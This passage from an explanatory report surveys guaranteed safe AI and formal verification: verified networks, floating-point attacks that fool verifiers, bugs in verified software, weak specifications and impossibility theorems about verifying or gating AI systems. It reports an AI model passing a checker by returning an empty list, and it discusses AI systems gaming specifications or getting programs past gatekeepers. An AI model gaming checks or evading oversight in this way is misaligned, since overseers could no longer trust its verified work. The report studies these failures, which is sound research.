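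A quantilizer's guarantee has the same form, with a person's behaviour in place of the random predictors. But a quantilizer's designer chooses C, while here C depends on how training works, and nobody has measured it. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training does not favour dangerous predictors for being dangerous. They acknowledge that danger could still happen to correlate with something that training does favour.

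They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan needs 20 false reassurances, and each occurs independently with probability 0.1, all 20 occur with probability 10⁻²⁰. But a single blind spot or hidden goal could cause all 20, and then the relevant probability is that of the single cause. R is also hard to measure because it has to cover the groups that do very well on the training objective. Random parameters almost never fall in those groups, so researchers can't estimate R by sampling.

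The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built around the predictor. It also measures danger by the ideal probabilities given the data, not by what would actually happen, and it doesn't establish that the data are good enough to reveal the hazards. So even if C and R are as small as the paper suggests, the accuracy of the world model is still a separate assumption.

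LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. Bengio has since told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

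### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice changed direction before it could test the central idea. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the plan for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers.

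One strand would have paid a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's modelling and proof tools. Dalrymple cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

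Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She says in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the £18 million meant for the cancelled strand will go to the tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

None of this refutes guaranteed safe AI, because the programme never tested a gatekeeper for a powerful general system. But the work has moved towards software, where models are most accurate and critics had the fewest doubts. Hatfield-Dodds had said he broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, though he didn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

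Guaranteed safe AI still faces the older problems. Ammann's example of a specification limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Impact penalties have trouble with this same baseline when doing nothing is dangerous. Ammann also lists as unsolved Dickson's problem of how an outsider can tell that a proof is about the system in front of her and not another one.

### When proofs become cheap

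Dalrymple was right about the speed of progress. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing such proofs. People had expected it to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. In a smaller experiment, agents running on three consumer subscriptions took three days to formalise another major theorem, about sums of three primes.

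This result shows that the labour of writing a proof, long the main reason so few engineers used formal verification, is disappearing. It doesn't show that every safety proof will be easy, because the agents followed a proof that mathematicians already had. According to Ammann's plan, proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may remain infeasible.

Nobody needs to read the 13 million lines, because Lean checks them. But people do have to trust Lean, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof pass. They also have to check that the agents proved the right statement. This was easy for Fermat's theorem, because the statement fits on one line, mathematicians agree on what it means, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's standard library.

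The specification "This system will not harm anybody" has no standard version to compare it with. When a computer can write and check the proof, people still have to get the specification and the world model right, and these are now the scarce part. Ammann makes nearly the same point when she says that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

When proofs are easy to produce, a bad specification also becomes more dangerous. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is very short. A human programmer wouldn't exploit this gap, but an AI system rewarded for finished proofs might. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. That is true, but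 the specification is then the easiest thing to exploit.

An obvious reply is that AI will soon write specifications and models too. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model, point out contradictions and invent cases that would surprise the people who wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems look for situations in which two candidate specifications disagree. Some specifications also take little work to write. When a program translates old code into a new language, the specification is that the new code must do what the old code did, including its mistakes.

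This will probably help a great deal, because a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has found it. For example, anyone can see that an empty list is the wrong answer. But failing to find flaws doesn't prove that there are none, and no equivalent of Lean can reject a model because it leaves out ice. Only observation of the world can do that, and a faster AI system doesn't shorten an experiment on a power grid or a human body.

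If the same AI system writes the specification, the model and the plan, it may make the same mistake in all three. Ammann therefore wants people to remain able to audit the models, and doesn't want to automate the modelling completely. This limits how much AI can speed up the work, since people have to read and understand what it has written.

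## Verified neural networks and verified software in use

Nobody has yet tested a gatekeeper for a powerful general AI system. But engineers have written machine-checked proofs that smaller systems are correct, and other people have since used, tested or attacked those systems, so there is evidence about which premises fail.

### What a network verifier proves

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It either reports that the way is clear or recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers therefore tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

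Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives each piece of advice a score. Earlier certification tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every combination of five continuous quantities. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead proved statements of the form "for every input in this region, the output stays within these limits". For example, it proved that all 42 networks it checked never output that the way is clear when the other aircraft is directly ahead. For networks that classify images, the region usually contains every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the verifier has to show that the label stays the same.

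A small example shows how a verifier works. The units of these networks compute a weighted sum and replace it with 0 if it is negative. Suppose a network's output is

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

and we want to prove that y is never negative when x is between 0 and 2. The quick method puts limits on each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2, which isn't enough. The verifier then splits the region at x = 1. Below 1, the second term is 0, so y is at least 0. Above 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so y is again at least 0.

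An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so a verifier that split on every one would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues split only when they had to, which was often for only about a tenth of the units. Even so, checking one property took more than four and a half days of computation for 41 networks, and the program timed out on four others.

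The verifier also revealed a mistake in a specification. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, but they found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The violations turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

None of these proofs covers the sensors that supply the five numbers or the aircraft that has to make the turn. The proofs also assume that the onboard computer calculates what the mathematics prescribes, and the most successful attacks have targeted this assumption.

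### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. The common single-precision format can store 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. In this format, calculating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Double precision, which keeps more digits, gives 1 either way. Running a network can involve millions of such operations, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware and software, and sometimes from one run to the next.

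Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in the verifier itself because exact arithmetic was too slow. They kept checking the accumulated error, but acknowledged that these checks didn't guarantee correct results.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit the gap. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and used a verifier called MIPVerify, which is supposed either to prove that no allowed change to an image alters its label or to produce a change that does. Their attack had three steps:

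1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that its label is safe.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed version of the image that comes very close to changing the label.
3. Make tiny random changes to that version until the real program mislabels it.

They tried this on 32 images of each kind with five programs for running the network, a total of 320 cases. They succeeded in 82 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs, each time finding an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. They succeeded in half of the 64 cases that used the program with the largest rounding errors, which takes a shortcut to run faster.

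The same attack didn't work on CROWN, a verifier whose looser limits acted as a safety margin. When those limits are too loose to decide a case, CROWN returns no verdict. It could verify 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. However, when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the image, they fooled CROWN too, with all five programs.

Proving safety for slightly larger changes than one intends to claim leaves a margin for error. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee, because nobody has proved how large the margin must be, and an attacker can design a network that magnifies the error. A margin still seems sensible for a developer who trained the network herself and faces no attacker. Her choice of margin is an engineering judgement, though, so the theorem alone no longer supports her conclusion.

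*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness, which people often confuse. A verifier is theoretically sound if its limits on the network's output hold for the exact real-number calculation, and practically sound if they hold for every result that the deployed network can produce. More careful arithmetic inside the verifier helps only with theoretical soundness, since the deployed network will still round its numbers.

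To test for practical soundness, they hid switches in a network that classifies digits. One switch used the sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 to detect the computer's numerical precision. With this switch, the network labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Other switches detected the order of addition. With one of them, a graphics processor running the popular PyTorch software labelled 0.11 per cent of images correctly when it handled them one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

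They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on these networks:

| What the hidden switch detects | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

The hardest version adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. In the written order the answer is 512. If the computer starts with the huge number, each 1 disappears as it is added, and the answer is 0. Szász and colleagues tried eight combinations of software, processor and batch size, and none of them set off this switch. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because nobody can list every order that a complicated system might use. That is the right standard for a guarantee, although it is little help in estimating how often ordinary networks fail.

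These switches don't arise by accident, so the result matters most to people who want to use a network from a source they don't trust, who also have the most to gain from a proof.

The premise can be repaired by restricting how the network runs. Szász and colleagues proved that one standard way of calculating limits is practically sound if the computer adds in a known, fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network to coarsely rounded values, so that rounding removes small errors. An engineer can check whether these restrictions hold.

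Differential privacy has already had a similar repair. It adds enough random noise to published statistics that nobody can tell much about any one person in the data. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), an attack exploited floating-point arithmetic to break this protection. SampCert, a newer piece of software, includes more than 12,000 lines of proof about the programs that generate the noise, and Amazon uses it in a commercial service. Its users still have to trust the tool that turns the verified code into the code Amazon runs.

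### The size of network that verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 verification tools. The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters, the numbers that a network learns, to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The largest network accounted for only 18 of the 3,618 problems, and its inclusion doesn't mean that the tools could solve them. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had released a model with a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

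The teams behind two of the tools offer a method based on statistical prediction that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another entrant can report a property as proved when its search finds no violation, an answer its author calls "high-confidence but unsound".

Rounding still causes trouble for the judges. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance when checking claimed violations, so if one tool proved a property and another produced a violation of it, both could count as correct. In 2026 they applied the original limits exactly and ran every claimed violation on the same version of the software. Ladner and colleagues say this makes borderline results reproducible, but that they may still depend on the software that runs the network.

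The tool that finished second, vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI coding agent, which two researchers directed over two months. AI may therefore quickly extend verification to larger networks. But even a verifier fast enough for a trillion parameters would need a property to prove. Katz and colleagues could write their specifications as limits on distances, angles and scores, whereas nobody knows how to describe "a misleading answer" as a region in a language model's output.

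### Bugs around verified servers

Ordinary software is easier to specify, and proofs about it have been in use for longer. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to act like one, even if messages go missing or a machine crashes. The protocols that coordinate them are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

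| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol | 0 | |
| The interface between verified code and everything else | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot before saving the new one |
| The verification tools | 3 | A build program reported success after the prover had crashed |
| The specification | 2 | A check tested the wrong variable, so it always passed |

Most of the interface bugs came from assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi's server relied on each client request arriving in one piece, and crashed when one didn't. Chapar's servers relied on the network never losing or duplicating a message, but used a communication method that allows both. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang.

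One of these crashes happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory while listing the requests it had missed. The proof covered the contents of the list but not the memory needed to make it.

The tool bugs were potentially worse. IronFleet's prover came with incompatible libraries that made it crash. The build program did not detect the crash and reported that verification had succeeded, even for programs with false assertions. A developer could have seen a series of successful checks without the prover ever having run.

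One of the specification bugs is open to dispute. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that the server would carry out a repeated request twice, and the modified code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification allowed this and had never meant to rule it out. Somebody who relied on the word "verified" might well have assumed that the specification did rule it out.

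Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones were much larger and had far more users. But they looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked.

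They also explain that a mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, lets it through. Interface code is unverified, so a single mistake there is enough to cause a bug. Of the three systems, IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts, and it had no interface bugs.

### A verified compiler and a verified kernel

A compiler translates programmers' code into processor instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement reveals a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used.

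CompCert, one of the 11, has a proof that much of its translation is correct. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified part that first processes the program. Two more came from CompCert's description of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, but the next tool in the chain caught the error. They found no wrong-code bugs in the middle of the compiler, where CompCert optimises the program, although every other compiler had them there.

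CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the unverified part. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which testers could find no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. The random test programs didn't use strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the result doesn't cover those.

In both studies, the researchers found none of the errors that the proofs were meant to exclude, and the errors they did find were in the premises. This is partly true by definition, because if a proof is correct, any error must be in its premises. But the premises were few enough that the proofs still saved work. In the distributed systems, the faulty interface code, tools and specifications typically ran to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these parts alone that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

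Some teams publish their premises so that other people can do the same. seL4 is a verified kernel, the core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to the hardware. According to the seL4 team, the proof that it behaves as specified rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the team has not proved, including these premises:

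- About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and so is a similar amount for other processors.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- The team has correctly identified every condition needed for its treatment of virtual memory. Here, it tells readers, "you have to trust us".

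The separate proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can escape. The team writes, "We know this not to be the case." For example, a program may be able to work out a secret from how long another program takes, and the proof doesn't cover timing. The proof shows only that secrets don't leak through the channels in the model. The phrase "proved confidential" would mislead a buyer who hasn't read the list of assumptions.

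seL4's assumptions reduce the code that somebody must trust from many thousands of lines to a few small pieces, which is important. The seL4 team therefore says that the assumptions are "not limitations or problems", but this is too generous, since a faulty device could still overwrite the kernel. The list of assumptions can also get shorter. On some processors the team no longer has to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool checks the compiler's output.

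### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

AI agents can now write verified software, and the bugs appear in the same places as in earlier verified software. Agents recently wrote a version of zlib, a common compression library, in the language Lean and proved it correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing it with a large number of automatically generated inputs. sambowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, put the number of test runs at 105 million. The tests exposed two bugs, both outside the verified code. One was a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, and the other could make the program fail in a way that no specification covered.

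Trail of Bits found that the bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. But the newsletter Computer Things calls faults in provers "so much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong". Wrong specifications are far more common, and some are hard to spot even when the specification is a single line.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) contains a real case of the empty-list trick. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Apart from requiring the result to be in order, the specification said that, for every number x:

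x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and appears exactly once in the result.

An empty list satisfies this plausible-looking specification, because "x is in the result" and "x appears exactly once in the result" are then both false for every x. A language model returned the empty list, and the checker accepted it. The specification should have required separately that the result contain the same numbers as the input and that no number appear twice.

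*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code in Lean, lists many faults of this kind. One specification accepts a program that always returns −1, and several others lose part of their meaning because of missing brackets. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic check that a proof refers to its specification at all, but notes that the check would still pass a specification defined as "true".

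These examples come from short exercises, but real software has the same problem. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) turned 500 reported issues from real projects into tasks with formal specifications. When AI agents had to write their own specifications, they did no better than agents working without any, and only 56 per cent of their specifications passed an audit. The usual fault was that a specification covered only part of the required behaviour.

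Attempting a proof sometimes reveals a mistake in the specification. *KVerus* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for Rust code, gives an example in which repeated failures led an expert to notice that a specification lacked two necessary conditions. This works when the mistake makes the theorem false or impossible to prove. When a specification requires too little, the proof gets easier, so nobody has a reason to recheck it.

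Fonseca and colleagues tested for specifications that were too weak by disabling random parts of a verified program and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the disabled part. A developer could similarly expose the weakness in the sorting specification by replacing the program with one that does nothing.

But this test doesn't help when the program and the specification contain the same mistake. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports such a case in security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. A routine for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes, packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The specification had the same error, so every proof succeeded, and the routine also passed the tests for the smallest size. Tests with known answers for the larger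 sizes exposed the fault. Without those answers, someone would have had to find it by comparing the specification with the published standard line by line.

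## Impossibility proofs and their own assumptions

The verified programs in the last section failed because assumptions in their proofs were false. Several recent papers prove that no method can verify AI systems in general, and Großmann cites results of this kind to argue that alignment isn't solvable. These proofs also rest on assumptions, most of which are false for systems built to be verified.

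### Programs that nobody can predict

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had a program H that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about this program either way, so H can't exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue is wrong if even one author reads her book's entry and does the opposite.

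Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result from stopping to nearly everything a program does. No method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns the program's behaviour and only some programs have it. The theorem applies to "never deletes a file" but not to "is less than 100 lines long", which concerns the code.

Nayebi proved positive results about corrigible agents, but also an impossibility result of this kind. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P internally, does nothing else while P is running, and misbehaves if P stops. A method that could determine whether any given agent will ever misbehave could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and no method can do that for all programs.

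Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which he describes as an open problem, is true. It is short and anybody can read it, but nobody could certify it as safe without first proving the conjecture.

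### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi's result holds only if there is no time limit. If nothing in the agent or its environment is random, a verifier can check whether the agent misbehaves within its first thousand steps by simulating those steps. For agents that involve chance, Nayebi proposed running many simulations. He stated that a fast randomised check can decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within the time limit is exactly zero.

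Sampling can't establish that an agent never misbehaves. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of a million, a thousand simulations will probably all be clean. A thousand clean runs do show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent misbehaves in fewer than about three runs in a thousand, but only in the simulated environment.

A short argument, which isn't in the paper, suggests that a cleverer check wouldn't help. Suppose a puzzle consists of a hundred yes-or-no choices, and a proposed solution is easy to check, but finding one may be very hard. An agent makes the choices at random and misbehaves only if they solve the puzzle. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and may otherwise be as low as one in 10³⁰. A fast check for whether an agent's chance of misbehaving is exactly zero would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a puzzle of this kind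 has a solution, however many choices it involves. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and most experts believe that none exists.

Pérez-Acle proved a related result for programs that involve no chance. If a checker finishes early enough, a program with a time limit can run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is always right must therefore take about the whole time limit on some programs, even very short ones. In the worst case, using the checker is no better than running the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the program can do no damage. A time limit makes the question answerable, but computing the answer may still take too long.

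### Three demands on a verifier

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, sets out three properties that people might want from a verifier:

- It is sound if it never approves a misaligned system.
- It is complete if it never rejects an aligned one.
- It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that two separate barriers prevent any verifier from having all three properties. A verifier can have any two of them. For example, one that approves everything is complete and tractable.

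One barrier to verification is computational. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for systems that can carry out any computation, no matter how long the verifier runs. Agarwal points out that deployed language models aren't strictly such systems, because they work with limited precision and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. But exactly verifying a neural network can still take exponentially long in the worst case.

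The other barrier is evidence, which Agarwal illustrates with a simple family of systems. Each system receives a number x between 0 and 1, and answers 1 if x is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if it answers 1 on at least 95 per cent of inputs, so its threshold must be at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't, but their answers differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no inputs in that interval can't tell them apart. To be sound it must reject both, so it can't be complete.

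A verifier that can read the threshold can decide the example by comparing it with 0.05. Agarwal defines a verifier as taking the whole system as input, but the proof lets it learn only from the answers to its queries. Even under that restriction, a single query at x = 0.05 distinguishes 0.04 from 0.06 and gives the right verdict on every threshold except 0.05 itself. Agarwal also proves that a verifier with n queries can wrongly reject a range of aligned thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, which is 0.05 for nine queries. But that proof sets the limit for alignment after the verifier has chosen its queries.

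The barrier is much more serious for a chatbot, because nobody can list its possible inputs or say which one would reveal a problem. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for models that can recognise a test, and states explicitly that it holds when "behavioral interaction is the sole source of evidence". This is the case for an outside auditor who can only question the model. A developer can also examine the weights, although they are of little use until somebody can interpret them.

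Agarwal's experiment doesn't test this barrier, though Agarwal presents the result as confirmation of the theorem. The experiment used a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, and a quick method that puts limits on each unit's output. The method proved the desired property on up to 49 per cent of the region of interest, but failed on 64 per cent and above. It reads the network's weights and makes no queries, so the failure came from its loose limits. Each of the 32 units switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the network is a simple linear function, so a computer could check the whole region exactly in a moment.

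### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that these limits apply to any AI system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself freely. To answer the objection that real computers are finite, he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every formal statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. So no method can decide in general whether a safety property holds on every possible finite machine. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one machine, though the search may be hopelessly long.

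He therefore assumes that one method must handle every property on every possible machine. Proofs about particular programs can still cover infinitely many cases. For example, Agarwal's paper opens with a sorting program that people can prove correct for lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita's main new theorem is that, under certain conditions, no method can tell for every system whether its next rewrite will preserve its safety. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

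The theorem is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a program answers every request with a whole number, and only the answer 0 is unsafe. Each rewrite raises the answer by 1, except that it turns a program that answers 7 into one that answers 0. The theorem applies here, because a method that could tell whether the next rewrite is safe would have to tell whether an arbitrary program answers 7. But a program that starts at 8 will move to 9, then 10, then 11, and so on. It never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will never answer 0.

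He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, since it would have to be just as general and so just as hard to verify. This argument assumes the supervisor must work out the first system's behaviour for itself. If the first system has to supply a proof with each rewrite, a simple proof checker is enough. He notes that under such schemes the system can't do safe things whose proofs are too complex.

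In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic gate that accepts or rejects a system's proposed updates. No gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, because an update can run the gate on its own code and perform well only if the gate rejects it. If each evaluation has a time limit and there are finitely many proposals, the gate can test them all. But it then judges them by a limited score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise that score and lower the true one. The time limit makes a guarantee possible, but the difficulty moves to choosing a score that tracks real improvement.

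*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies gates that sometimes make mistakes, and requires the total risk to stay finite while the system keeps accepting improvements forever. A gate that wrongly accepts one dangerous update in a thousand can't meet this requirement if dangerous updates never stop coming. But over ten updates, it has at most a 1 per cent chance of accepting a dangerous one.

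### Two rulebooks for a gatekeeper

Pérez-Acle's main theorem has a narrower subject than Gumbau Mezquita's. It concerns an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit, so Agarwal's barrier of evidence doesn't arise. Pérez-Acle asks whether two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, could cover every program if a machine must be able to check the evidence for each verdict.

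| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

A record of the program opening the safe proves a violation, but no finite record can prove that the program will never open it. For the third rule, a finite record can prove neither compliance nor violation, because an unanswered request may still get an answer, and answering one request doesn't guarantee that the next will be answered.

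The theorem assumes that programs can carry out any computation with no time limit, that the rules concern their behaviour and not their text, and that every verdict needs evidence a machine can check. Pérez-Acle states that a gatekeeper can still use a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and no forbidden ones, as long as it may reject other safe programs. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, already works this way.

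Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises by generating 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none in programs of any length. He left out programs whose safety he couldn't determine. The Goldbach program passed a test of a million steps. He concludes that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. This is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but much less so about an AI system that has a reason to get a program past the gatekeeper.

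### Any system and this system

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but add that "The keyword here is arbitrary." Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a proof about a particular program may still be possible, especially if the program was written with the proof in mind. For example, it is trivial to prove that a program won't open a safe if it contains no instruction that opens the safe and has no other way to open it.

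The safety of an individual program can also be impossible to prove, as Gumbau Mezquita's use of Gödel's incompleteness theorem suggests. A program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and open the safe if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program will never open the safe, but nobody can prove this from the axioms alone. An engineer can avoid this difficulty by not building such a program.

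Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always stop, using components and operations with proven properties. One of their designs passes every output to a judge and replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless default. This is nearly the toy theorem from the start of this report, and they acknowledge that the main difficulty is then defining the judge. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when an agent runs the model in a loop, because the judge assesses only one output at a time.

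Nobody designed today's frontier models to be verified. Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well, but it doesn't keep the model within a class that people know how to verify. Omohundro's answer to Dickson, that engineers should design systems so that proofs are possible, therefore doesn't apply to these models. Nayebi himself thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to agents that they can verify.

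This reply is right about current practice, but it doesn't follow from the theorems. Rice's theorem would still be true if frontier models were easy to verify. They are hard to verify because they are enormous, nobody understands their internal workings well enough, and nobody has a specification to check them against. Großmann is more careful than his paper's title suggests. He says the theorems are worst-case results, which limit the prospect of a general procedure without showing that every restricted system is hard to verify.

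### What a guarantee has to give up

The theorems do settle something. If a company claims to have a fast method that approves every safe AI system and no unsafe one, whatever the system and for all time, the claim is false. A guarantee that works has to give up at least one of these demands, and accept a premise or a cost in return:

| Demand to give up | Premise or cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
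| The method works for every system | The builders keep to designs that they can prove things about | The seL4 kernel |
| It approves everything safe | People accept the loss of some safe actions | A DNA synthesiser with an approved list |
| It covers all future behaviour at once | Somebody checks again before the time limit runs out | The car with a monitor and a backup |
| It learns only from the system's answers | Somebody can read the code or the weights | The ACAS Xu networks |
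| It is never wrong | The tests resemble the conditions of use | A quantilizer based on a surgeon's record |

A guarantee also needs a specification, which these theorems mostly assume. Pérez-Acle notes that his forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". So people would still have to define harm even with a perfect verifier, if one could exist.

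## What the cases share, and how to test a guarantee

Across the eight cases, critics mostly accept the proofs and dispute the premises. The table lists what each result proves and the premise it depends on most.

| Case | What is proved | Premise that carries most weight | Can anyone check it? | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | A robot unsure of its goal has a reason to let people switch it off | Its beliefs about people's goals and errors are sound | Only in part | Nobody has such a prior for human values |
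| Assistance games | The best pair of policies gets the human the most reward | The robot's model of how people act is right | Yes, when the tester knows the person's goal | Good enough in Minecraft, and undecidable from behaviour alone |
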